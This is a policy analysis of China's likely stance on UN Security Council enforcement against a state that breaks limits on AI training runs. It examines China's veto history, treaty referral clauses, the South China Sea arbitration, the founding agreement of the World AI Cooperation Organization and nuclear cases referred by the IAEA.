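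Unlike Russia, which wants AI rules to come from UN forums other than the Council, the United States objects to centralised global rules on AI in any forum. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that Washington totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In September 2026 he warned that dialogue on AI, in the Council or elsewhere, must not "drift toward global governance". He also denied that rapid progress in frontier AI was a reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026).

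France makes the clearest case for a Council role. In September 2026 it argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, including for harmful purposes, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. Slovenia, an elected member, asked in 2025 for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI and was willing to consider "concrete actions" by the Council. That December, Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece promised in a joint statement to keep following what AI means for the Council's mandate. The Stimson Center noted that the four took no position on AI governance, and attributed their caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in it. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had found that the Council was also divided, with some members preferring the General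 Assembly and specialised forums.

States that support a Council role rarely call for punishment. In the 2025 debate, none of the Council's fifteen members proposed sanctions against a state that develops dangerous AI. Sierra Leone wanted global norms that would hold governments accountable for AI systems with a foreseeable risk of undermining peace, and Somalia wanted the Council to encourage accountability mechanisms. Denmark and Guyana mentioned sanctions only as something AI could help monitor. The most direct call for enforcement came from Poland, which was not a Council member. Its president, Karol Nawrocki, said the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and "enforce standards limiting its use against humans".

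France and Britain were also silent on sanctions, so China's silence was normal for that debate and it would be unfair to read it as a refusal. However, China's willingness to discuss AI in the Council is not a sign that it would go further than they did.

### From a treaty to a vote

China has accepted referral clauses before, including the IAEA's when it joined the agency in 1984. That year it also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows any party to complain to the Security Council about another party's breach and requires all parties to cooperate with an investigation that the Council starts. China later ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members must bring especially grave cases to the attention of the General Assembly and the Council. It has also voted for sanctions on Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programmes. China could therefore plausibly sign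 an AI agreement with a referral clause.

The nuclear precedent is less reassuring than it looks, because China kept its nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state, so the referral system mostly threatens other countries, whereas a limit on training runs would apply to China's own laboratories. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are closer comparisons, since they ban the weapons for every member, including China.

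China has supported using the biological convention's complaint procedure in the Council. In November 2022 Russia proposed a commission to investigate its claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported. China and Russia voted in favour; France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against; and the ten elected members abstained. The vote shows that Beijing does not object in principle to a Council investigation under an arms treaty. But the complaint was against the United States and Ukraine, so the vote is weak evidence of what China would do if the accused were a friendly state.

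Neither accepting the Council's authority in general nor joining an AI treaty would commit China to any particular vote. Under the Charter, a permanent member needs no reason to vote against a sanctions draft. China could agree that X had broken the limit and still argue that the breach did not threaten the peace, or that inspectors should have more time.

China has its veto whether or not it joins an AI agreement, so keeping it out would not remove the veto. If the United States and its allies made an agreement without China, Chinese companies could sell chips to X without breaking it, and Beijing could dismiss the inspectors' findings as the work of a rival bloc. If China had joined a UN-centred treaty, it would have accepted the limit, helped to choose the inspectors and perhaps voted on their report. It could still veto the chip ban, but it would be protecting a state that had broken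 a rule China had agreed to. Since 2022 the General Assembly has also met within ten working days of any veto to debate it, so China would probably have to defend its veto to all UN members.

The drawback of China's membership would come earlier, during the negotiations, when Beijing could ask for a weaker referral clause or a rule that the agency may find a state in breach only by consensus. X's case might then never reach the Security Council. Whether China's participation would be worth such concessions depends on the text it was prepared to sign.

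Negotiators could make some penalties independent of the Council. The treaty might oblige its members to stop selling chips to any party that the agency found in breach. That party would have consented to the penalty when it joined the treaty, so China could hardly call it a unilateral sanction. China would have promised in advance to apply the penalty, and a veto in the Council would not release it from that promise.

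## The case that China's stance keeps the veto as a shield

In treaty talks, China might reject any penalty that took effect without the Council's approval. A suspicious government would conclude that Beijing wants enforcement in the one body where China can veto it. On this view, China risks nothing by sending AI cases to the Council. It can vote to punish countries it does not care about and veto sanctions on itself or a partner. By insisting on the UN, it also makes enforcement by anyone else look illegitimate.

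The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. China is a leading developer of AI, so other governments are likely to accuse it of breaking limits on dangerous AI.
2. China can veto any sanctions proposed in the Security Council.
3. China rejects sanctions that the Council has not authorised.
4. China puts sovereignty and non-interference ahead of other principles, which gives it public grounds for resisting inspection and punishment.
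5. Therefore, if states leave enforcement to the Council, China can block binding measures against itself or a partner and denounce any that others take without the Council.

### How well the premises hold

Only a country with very large data centres can break a limit on training runs, so China is one of the few likely offenders. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chinese companies now train some of the most capable models. The United States is at least as likely to face a complaint, but the argument only requires that China should expect some complaints too.

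China could also block any Charter amendment that abolished its veto. Amendments need ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, as Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) pointed out. China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, told the General Assembly in October 2026 that China had always used the veto with "utmost caution" but would not abandon its position on matters of principle, according to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026).

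In its 2025 concept paper on global governance, China's foreign ministry condemned unilateral sanctions as violations of international law. Although Washington can still restrict chip sales, this condemnation can influence other governments. India, for example, has long said it recognises only UN sanctions. If China vetoed the chip ban on Country X, a coalition could still stop its own sales, but it would find it harder to persuade countries like India to join.

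China showed in April 2026 how it can withhold the Council's approval. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran started a war in February, Bahrain proposed a resolution, on behalf of the Gulf states, to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The drafters removed the references to Chapter VII and to "all necessary measures", the Council's usual phrase for authorising force, but China and Russia still vetoed the text. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the General Assembly that Council resolutions must not give "a veneer of legitimacy" to unauthorised military operations, as UNifeed's *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO* (2026) reported. Beijing could make the same argument against a coalition that bombed X's data centre and then sought the Council's support.

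That veto had a diplomatic downside for China, though China was willing to accept it. Kuwait's ambassador told the Assembly that the Gulf states had negotiated for nearly three weeks and circulated six versions of the text. China buys much of its oil from those states, and Fu was careful to say that Beijing fully understood their concerns.

Sovereignty and non-interference have been part of China's diplomacy since 1954, when it agreed on the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence with India. *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN* (Fu, 2025) put respect for every country's sovereignty and territorial integrity first among the principles behind China's position on Ukraine. The ministry's concept paper gave sovereign equality the same priority.

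These principles could limit enforcement at two points. While states were negotiating an AI treaty, China could ask for narrow inspection rights, such as visits only to sites governments had declared. Once a case reached the Council, non-interference would no longer be a legal defence against Chapter VII sanctions, but China could still give it as a political reason for voting no. It did this for Syria, a partner, in September 2019, when it vetoed a draft resolution on the fighting in the country's north-west. Its ambassador argued that the world must fully respect Syria's sovereignty and listen to its government.

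### China's 22 vetoes

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) attributes 22 vetoes to China up to 7 April 2026. The government in Taiwan cast one of these in 1955, when it held China's seat, to keep Mongolia out of the UN. The People's Republic, which took over the seat in 1971, cast the other 21. In September 2026 it also vetoed a draft on monitoring sanctions on Iran, bringing its total to 22 as of early December.

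| Subject | Years | China's vetoes | Cast together with Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's civil war | 2011–2020 | 10 | 10 |
| War in Gaza | 2023, 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| Strait of Hormuz and Iran sanctions | 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| Myanmar | 2007 | 1 | 1 |
| Zimbabwe | 2008 | 1 | 1 |
| Venezuela | 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| North Korea | 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| Arab-Israeli conflict (an amendment) | 1972 | 1 | 1 |
| Bangladesh's UN membership | 1972 | 1 | 0 |
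| Guatemala peace mission | 1997 | 1 | 0 |
| Macedonia peacekeeping force | 1999 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 22 | 19 |

None of these drafts concerned China's own conduct. In the veto list on the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* page, the closest to a case against China is a draft the Soviet Union vetoed in March 1979, when China was fighting a border war with Vietnam. But such a list cannot show how often China's veto has protected it, because governments seldom propose resolutions that are certain to fail. Diplomats call this the "pocket veto", and Security Council Report noted that it leaves few written records.

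The evidence that China protects partners is stronger. The 2008 draft on Zimbabwe would have imposed an arms embargo and frozen the assets of President Robert Mugabe and other officials. A February 2017 draft on Syria is an even closer parallel to the case of Country X. In 2015 the Council, including China, had unanimously created a team of investigators to establish who was using chemical weapons in Syria, which had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier. The investigators concluded that government forces had carried out several chlorine attacks. France, the United Kingdom and the United States then proposed sanctions on people and organisations linked to the attacks. Nine members voted in favour, which would have been enough to pass the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it. China's ambassador argued that the investigations were still under way and that it was too early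 for a final conclusion.

China helped set up an inspection system, then blocked punishment when the inspectors found against a friendly government. It could respond the same way to an inspectors' report on X.

Other vetoes do not fit the pattern. China vetoed American drafts on Gaza that it considered too favourable to Israel. In *Remarks by Ambassador Dai Bing*, Dai (2024) justified the second veto partly by citing the Arab states' strong dissatisfaction with the text.

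Two of China's solo vetoes concerned Taiwan. In 1997 China blocked a UN observer mission to Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan, then let the mission go ahead ten days later, once the two governments had reached an understanding. After Macedonia established relations with Taiwan in January 1999, China blocked an extension of peacekeeping there, though it officially argued that the force had finished its work. In these cases China used the veto as leverage for an interest of its own. If X's government had quarrelled with Beijing over Taiwan, China might well let the chip ban pass.

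### Proposals to limit the veto

UN members have made three main attempts to restrain the veto without amending the Charter. China has gone along with one of them and stayed out of the other two.

The General Assembly's debates on vetoes stem from resolution 76/262, which it adopted in April 2022. The 83 sponsors included France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China or Russia. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so China did not formally oppose it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution*, China's representative favoured Assembly discussions when the Council could not act, but warned that the new mandate would probably cause "procedural confusion". Liu, in *China 'agrees with' UN move to debate Security Council veto*, described China's position as support with reservations.

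Security Council Report found that every permanent member that has used its veto since then has spoken in the debate that followed, though the resolution does not require it to. China has used these debates to defend its vetoes on North Korea, Gaza, Hormuz and Iran. The debates make a veto more public but do not override it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) noted after the Iran veto of September 2026.

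In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree, collectively and voluntarily, not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocities. France is the only permanent member among the 107 states that support the proposal. The same year, a group of smaller states launched a code of conduct under which any member of the Council promises not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France and the United Kingdom are among the 130 states that support it. China, Russia and the United States have endorsed neither initiative. Pressure from the same three countries reportedly kept a call for restraint in using the veto out of the final document of the 2005 World Summit.

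China's refusal to sign the two pledges fits the shield argument, but it is weak evidence, because the United States has also refused. Signing would also make little difference to X, since the pledges cover atrocity crimes and an oversized training run is not one, so China could sign both and still veto the chip ban.

The "Uniting for Peace" procedure might matter more. Since 1950 it has let the Assembly recommend collective measures when a veto stops the Council from acting. Nine Council members can send the Assembly a case in a procedural vote, which no one can veto, or the Assembly can take up the case itself. In 2022 China expressly accepted that the Assembly can hold emergency sessions. The Assembly could therefore recommend that states stop selling chips to X, but not require them to. It is unclear whether China would still call such a boycott "unilateral" if two-thirds of the Assembly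 had recommended it.

### The South China Sea award

China's response to rulings against itself is another test of whether it would accept enforcement. The best-known case began in January 2013, when the Philippines started arbitration against China over the South China Sea. Both countries had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes third-party settlement compulsory for many disputes. In 2006 China had used its right to exclude some subjects, including maritime boundaries. China refused to take part in the arbitration, arguing that the case was really about boundaries and sovereignty over islands.

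The tribunal found it had jurisdiction over most of the claims. On 12 July 2016 it ruled that China had no legal basis to claim historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which covers most of the sea. The convention makes such awards final and binding, but China's foreign ministry declared this one null and void the same day.

Beijing has not softened its position since then. When 14 governments issued a joint statement on the award's tenth anniversary, the ministry answered with a long list of China's claims, which China Daily reprinted in *China issues statement on certain countries' playing up of South China Sea* (2026). The ministry repeated that China neither accepts nor recognises the award and that its sovereignty and maritime rights "shall under no circumstances be affected" by it, according to Global Times' *China rejects joint hype over South China Sea Arbitral Award*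 (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary* that China's ambassador in Manila called the ruling "thoroughly illegal".

China did not need its veto to defy the tribunal, because the convention has no body that can enforce an award. The case is more useful as a guide to what China might do before any Council vote. If an AI agency found that a Chinese laboratory had broken a training limit, Beijing could argue that the project concerned national security and was therefore outside the agency's jurisdiction. It could then refuse to cooperate and dismiss the finding as void.

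Still, China treats territory as a core interest, and it has behaved differently over trade. When it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted compulsory rulings that it could not veto. In 2014 it lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets, and it abolished the export quotas the following year. Defiance could have brought authorised retaliation against its exports. China will evidently accept binding enforcement when membership is valuable and defiance carries a real penalty. It is hard to predict whether China would treat a limit on training runs more like a trade rule or a territorial dispute. That may depend on how closely its military is involved.

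### From effect to motive

The argument gives a strong account of what China's stance makes possible, but a much weaker one of why China takes that stance.

One difficulty with this argument is that all five permanent members have the same protection, by design. In 1945 China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States declared that permanent members could not be expected to act on a matter as serious as peace because of a decision they had not agreed to. The United States rejects UN control of AI, but it could also veto sanctions on itself. In October 1986 it vetoed a draft resolution calling for compliance with an International Court of Justice judgment that it had acted unlawfully in supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. China has never used its veto so directly to protect itself from a ruling.

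China has also cast fewer vetoes in total than Russia or the United States, but it has cast more than the United States since the beginning of 2007. By early December 2026, Russia and the Soviet Union had cast 158 vetoes and the United States 94. Since the beginning of 2007, Russia has cast 41, China 18 and the United States 12.

Russia joined China in all 18 of those vetoes, and its veto alone would have defeated each draft. China last cast a veto alone in 1999. It often abstains and leaves the veto to Russia, on subjects such as sanctions in Mali and weapons in outer space. Both countries have long favoured a referendum on independence in Western Sahara, for example, but Russia alone vetoed an American draft in October 2026 that would have ended preparations for one (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). This record makes it harder to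 predict how China would vote on X if Russia were willing to let the chip ban pass. China might be reluctant to veto alone, or it might have been saving its veto for a more important case.

China's motives are hard to establish even when its votes are clear, and neither official quoted here is a neutral witness. In March 2026 the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said China and Russia were obstructing the committee that oversees sanctions on Iran "because they want to protect their partner", according to Dawn's *US clashes with Russia and China at UN over Iran* (2026). In October, Sun Lei responded to similar criticism by saying that China had "no selfish interests" in the Iranian nuclear issue.

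Many of the vetoes on Syria have another plausible explanation. In February 2011 China voted for sanctions on Libya's leaders, and in March it abstained when the Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO's air campaign then helped rebels overthrow the Libyan government, and Chinese officials complained that the alliance had exceeded its mandate. China may have vetoed later drafts on Syria partly because it feared the same would happen there. The vetoes still protected the Syrian government, but this motive would matter less in a vote on a chip ban that ruled out force.

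China's AI documents also don't fit the shield argument very well. A government that wanted the veto for protection would have good reason to demand a central role for the Security Council, but China has written mostly about the General Assembly, where it has one vote and no veto. A defender of the argument could reply that China doesn't need to ask for that role. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions, so if an AI treaty has no penalties of its own, enforcement would fall to the Council anyway.

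Internal instructions to Chinese negotiators would be the most direct evidence of intent, but they are unlikely to become public soon. The next best evidence would be China's demands in treaty talks. The shield explanation would become much more convincing if China accepted strict inspections but rejected automatic trade penalties for violators and insisted that only the Security Council could impose any. It would be more convincing still if China also wanted an agency that could find a breach only by consensus. Requests for weak inspections and light penalties for everyone would be more ambiguous, since a government might make them just to protect its AI industry from regulation.

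China could provide evidence against this argument by accepting automatic penalties on its own laboratories, or by promising not to veto sanctions on any state that inspectors had found in breach. A government that valued the veto mainly as protection would be unlikely to make that promise, and so far none of the five permanent members has made it for AI.

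## The case that enforcement is not the aim, and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both cases so far assume that Beijing cares a good deal about how the Security Council would handle Country X, but it may not. On a third reading, China's AI diplomacy aims to promote development, win partners and influence norms, and its documents leave out penalties because penalties would serve none of these aims. If China wants Kenya or Indonesia to buy Chinese AI, send engineers to Shanghai for training and support its resolutions at the UN, it has little reason to bring up inspections.

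The shield argument doesn't easily explain why China writes so much about the General Assembly and so little about the Security Council, where it has a veto. This reading does, because most of the Assembly's members are developing countries, the states China wants to attract. It also explains why China has added detail on training, data and energy since 2023.

The main evidence that enforcement is not China's aim is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In UN negotiations, China is limited to what 192 other states will accept. China proposed WAICO and hosts it, so WAICO's founding agreement is a better guide to the kind of institution China wants.

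### From a proposal to 38 signatories

On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The conference published China's action plan the same day. Deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

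Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the project as a response to developing countries' desire for help in closing the digital divide.

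Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Laos sent ministers to sign, while the United States did not join.

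Eight more governments signed in late July, bringing the total to 37. China Central Television's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that Dominica signed on 30 July and that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. In November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The extra one may be China itself, because the ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions Wang Yi's signature separately from those of the 29 earlier signatories.

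The term "founding member" overstates the signatories' status for now. A state that signs an agreement of this kind becomes a party only when it ratifies, and WAICO's agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Xinhua reported, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify and promised to keep working to get the organisation running. Two other states still had to ratify before WAICO could legally exist.

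### What members agree to

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has written the fullest legal commentary on the agreement. Article 2 sets out four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and to deal with its risks together. "Non-discriminatory" is probably aimed at American export controls, as similar phrases in China's earlier documents were.

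Article 3 sets out functions to serve these purposes and limits them to civilian AI. WAICO is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members, help them build capacity, and encourage joint research and open-source software. Its other functions are to align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, promote global AI governance, and work with other international organisations.

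The matching platform is the most commercial of these functions. It would connect governments that need AI systems with suppliers, many of them presumably Chinese because the United States is outside the organisation. Common standards could also favour Chinese suppliers over time. If a dozen governments write their rules around Chinese products, switching to a competitor becomes more expensive.

The agreement creates only two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat that supports it. The Council makes decisions at an annual plenary session, elects its own chairperson, and can set up subsidiary bodies. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and Magliveras noted that the agreement has no admission criteria. A government therefore doesn't have to show that it tests its AI models or has any law on AI before it joins.

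Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into ten classes and has an extra class for the poorest. WAICO can also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It can earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras took to mean selling services. This is a sensible way to fund training courses and joint laboratories, but it would not suit an inspectorate, because inspectors might have to report on a company that was paying part of their budget.

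A member can leave WAICO by giving at least a year's written notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, and the notice period matters there because a state that leaves frees itself from inspections and from its promise not to build a bomb. The only continuing duty Magliveras mentioned for a state leaving WAICO is to pay the contributions it owes.

### Fourteen votes, or twenty

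Under Article 7, the Council decides by consensus. If members have exhausted every effort to reach consensus, a draft needs the votes of two-thirds of the members "present and voting". A session is valid only if at least two-thirds of all members attend.

With 29 members, two-thirds is 19.33, so at least 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, two-thirds is 13.33, so a decision needs 14 votes. Magliveras put the figure at 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent, just short of two-thirds. With three members, at least two must attend, and if only two do, both must vote in favour. Magliveras thought one vote would be enough, but one out of two is only half.

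| Members | Must attend | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The table assumes that nobody abstains. In many international bodies, an abstaining member does not count as voting. If WAICO adopts that rule, abstentions would lower the number of votes needed. With 20 members present and one abstaining, 13 votes out of 19 would be enough.

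Magliveras's underlying worry still applies after the correction. If WAICO starts work with three members, two of them can make decisions for an organisation that is supposed to serve the world. They could approve the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the first guidelines, and later members would inherit all of these. China has already ratified, so it will be one of the first three.

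However, no member has a veto, including China. With 29 members voting, it takes ten to block a decision, and with three voting, the other two could outvote China. China has therefore helped to write an agreement under which it can be outvoted, as it can on the IAEA's Board of Governors. That risk is easier to accept in a body that decides on workshops and standards than in one that could close a data centre, so the voting rule is only modest evidence against the shield argument.

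### If Country X were a member

Magliveras's commentary describes no procedure for inspecting a member, no definition of a breach, no power to suspend anyone and no duty to report to the Security Council. It does not cover every article, so it may have left out a minor clause. But Magliveras, a lawyer, criticises the quorum and so would be very unlikely to leave out a power to inspect.

Suppose Country X had joined WAICO before it began its forbidden training run. Another member could raise the matter at the annual session, since one of the organisation's purposes is to address AI risks together. The Council might adopt a statement of concern, by a two-thirds vote if X refused to join a consensus, or ask a subsidiary body to study large training runs. X could still attend training courses and buy AI services through the matching platform. If the run belonged to a military programme, X could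 argue that WAICO had no right to discuss it.

General treaty law would not help much either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend a treaty with respect to a state that has seriously breached it. But WAICO's purposes and functions do not include a cap on training runs, so X would have broken a limit in a different treaty.

Defenders of the hopeful reading can fairly reply that nobody should expect penalties in an agreement on cooperation. Governments join the postal union to deliver letters and the IAEA partly to accept inspections, and the same government can want both. China may have kept WAICO simple so that it could sign up dozens of states within a year, and may be willing to discuss enforcement in another forum. WAICO therefore does not show that China opposes enforcement. But China did choose to build a cooperation body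 first, when negotiations on the limits that an enforcement body would apply had not begun.

### A main channel and a second one

WAICO seems hard to reconcile with China's insistence that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described the organisation as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. WAICO fits none of the three meanings of "UN-centred" very well. About a fifth of UN members have signed, the General Assembly did not create it, and the Security Council has no role in it.

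China responds that WAICO supplements the UN. The foreign ministry describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Article 3 of the agreement commits the organisation to promoting "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". China had already said that it would talk to Washington about AI while keeping the UN as the main channel, so it evidently accepts other channels alongside the UN.

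*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), an article from the Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily*, also complained that governance was lagging behind the technology and badly fragmented, and that developing countries were seriously under-represented. The complaint about speed has some force, given that the UN's Global Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. The complaint about fragmentation is harder to reconcile with founding another organisation, unless that organisation actually feeds its work into the UN.

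WAICO is outside the UN, but its members could still tie it closely to the Security Council by treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects its members' chemical plants, is also outside the UN, and its founding convention has a clause for referring cases to the Council. WAICO's agreement allows it to cooperate with other international organisations, which could support a formal link with the UN later, but this falls well short of a duty to report violators.

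### Influence, and what it could do in the Council

Magliveras reported that Basu, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in May 2026, suggested that China would use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. If 38 governments have already agreed on guidelines in Shanghai, they will probably bring them to New York and Geneva, where other delegations will have to respond.

Magliveras expected this influence to be considerable. He argued that the UN's own AI initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty, so an organisation that did produce rules would be hard to keep out of the Global Dialogue. He also imagined the UN's Scientific Panel drafting a legal instrument on AI with WAICO's work as one of its cornerstones. This is unlikely under the Panel's present mandate, which restricts it to non-prescriptive reports. WAICO could more plausibly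 exert influence through the General Assembly, where its members can sponsor resolutions together.

Magliveras also cited a commentary for the BRICS Expert Council in Russia that connected WAICO with BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. The BRICS members Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran have all signed, but so have Serbia, Georgia, Brunei and Dominica, which are not obvious members of any anti-Western bloc. Magliveras thought WAICO's promoters were looking mainly to Asia and Africa, and possibly Latin America, and were not much concerned with Western states.

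The cost to China is modest so far. Xi promised developing countries a combined 5,000 AI training places over five years, which fits Chatham House's view that Beijing is balancing global ambition against financial restraint. In return, China gains a headquarters in Shanghai, a part in setting standards, and regular meetings with governments that might otherwise rely on American companies.

This kind of influence could affect Security Council decisions without a veto. Seven of the fifteen members can defeat a chip ban on X by abstaining. At least three of the Council's 2026 members, China, Russia and Pakistan, have signed the WAICO agreement. If more signatories won seats and came to see limits on AI as a way for rich countries to protect their lead, the draft resolution might fail with no permanent member voting against it. This is speculative, since signing an agreement on AI cooperation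 doesn't oblige Brazil or Kenya to vote with China, and some signatories might be among the first to want protection from a dangerous project in another country.

### Whether a cooperation body can acquire rules

The most serious objection to this reading is that WAICO may change. Ma Zhaoxu described technical and ethical guidelines as a beginning. The agreement already allows the organisation to align members' governance rules, and the Council could create a subsidiary body to test models without any amendment. Magliveras went further and thought WAICO could produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty.

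Other international organisations started with weak enforcement and strengthened it later. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that dates from the 1940s, spent decades mostly writing standards and helping governments to apply them. In 1999 it began compulsory audits of how well its members supervise air safety. World trade rules changed even more. Until 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Since then, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

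But both changes took about half a century, and governments agreed to them because they already depended on what the organisation offered. Airlines needed access to foreign airports, and exporters needed foreign markets. WAICO does not yet offer anything its members depend on that much. If its matching platform became an important source of computing power or advanced models, members might accept safety checks in exchange for access, and losing that access would be a real penalty.

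The IAEA began with a roughly similar bargain. Its founders wanted to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and a state that received the agency's help had to let inspectors check that it was not using that help for weapons. From 1957, the agency's Statute provided for promotion, inspection and reporting noncompliance to the Security Council. The agency later expanded its inspections greatly, building on powers it already had. WAICO's functions include promotion but not inspection.

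Magliveras's suggestion that WAICO could pass binding rules by itself also looks optimistic. An international organisation can bind its members only as far as its founding treaty allows, and the verbs "align", "promote" and "encourage" are a weak basis for a duty to obey. Members could write a protocol with binding obligations, but each would have to consent to it. The United States would remain outside unless it changed its policy, so the rules would not cover many of the companies most likely to train dangerous models.

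The objection makes it harder to say with confidence where WAICO will be in twenty years, but it barely affects what the organisation can do about X now. Its first guidelines may be more informative than its founding agreement. A requirement that members report large training runs, for example, would be hard to explain as a way to gain diplomatic support.

### Where the three readings part

The readings overlap more than their advocates might admit. A government can want partners and influence in ordinary times and still use its veto when one of them is in trouble. But the readings predict different behaviour on three points.

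One question is whether China's vote depends on who is accused. If the hopeful reading is right, a clear finding by inspectors should matter more than the accused country's friendship with Beijing. The shield argument predicts that China would veto the chip ban if the accused were a partner, but let it pass if the accused were a country it cared little about. On the third reading, China would look mainly at how African, Asian and Latin American governments had lined up, and would avoid being isolated from them. China's veto of the Gulf states' draft on the Strait of Hormuz fits this view poorly.

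The readings also differ on whether China would accept measures it cannot block, such as trade penalties that take effect as soon as an agency finds a breach. A government that wanted the Council to enforce AI rules should have no deep objection to such measures, while one that valued its veto as protection would resist them strongly. If China's main aim is development, it might accept penalties in return for an end to chip controls or guaranteed access to technology for poorer countries, much as states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for help with nuclear power.

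The hopeful reading requires China to see advanced AI as a threat to peace, because Council sanctions depend on a finding that such a threat exists. The shield argument holds whether or not China sees one, since Beijing could recognise the danger in X's data centre and still protect X. The third reading depends on China seeing AI mainly as an economic opportunity with risks that governments can manage at home. If Chinese leaders came to believe that a training run abroad could endanger their population, they would be unlikely to set enforcement aside for the sake of training places and goodwill.

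## How China voted when nuclear cases reached the Council

Since 1993 the IAEA has reported North Korea, Iran and Syria to the Security Council for breaking their nuclear safeguards agreements, and China was on the agency's Board each time. These cases are the closest precedents for an inspectors' report on Country X, so they can help show whether China's vote depends on which country is accused.

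China can vote on a nuclear case twice, first on the IAEA Board in Vienna and then in the Security Council in New York. Its Board vote is mostly a signal, while its Council vote can decide the outcome. China has opposed reporting a case to the Council and then let the Council respond to it. It has also apparently supported reporting a case and then resisted action in the Council.

Council votes are public, but the Board votes behind closed doors and the IAEA does not officially publish the results, as Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* noted. The Board figures below therefore come mainly from what diplomats told reporters and researchers. Each tally lists votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

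| Year | Accused | Board vote | China on the Board | Council vote | China in the Council | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | North Korea | 28–2–4 | Against | 13–0–2 | Abstained | Appeal to North Korea, no sanctions |
| 2003 | North Korea | 31–0–2 | Probably in favour | None | – | Spoken expression of concern |
| 2005 | Iran | 22–1–12 | Abstained | None | – | Breach found, report postponed |
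| 2006 | Iran | 27–3–5 | In favour | Six resolutions, 2006–2010 | In favour | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| 2006–2017 | North Korea | None | – | Ten resolutions, all 15–0 | In favour | Sanctions |
| 2011 | Syria | 17–6–11 | Against | None | – | No action |
| 2022 | North Korea | None | – | 13–2–0 | Against | China and Russia vetoed new sanctions |
| 2024 | North Korea | None | – | 13–1–1 | Abstained | Russia vetoed the expert panel's renewal |
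| June 2025 | Iran | 19–3–11 | Against | None on the finding | – | Breach found, report postponed |
| September 2026 | Iran | 23–3–8 | Against | 11–2–2 | Against | China and Russia vetoed the expert panel's renewal |

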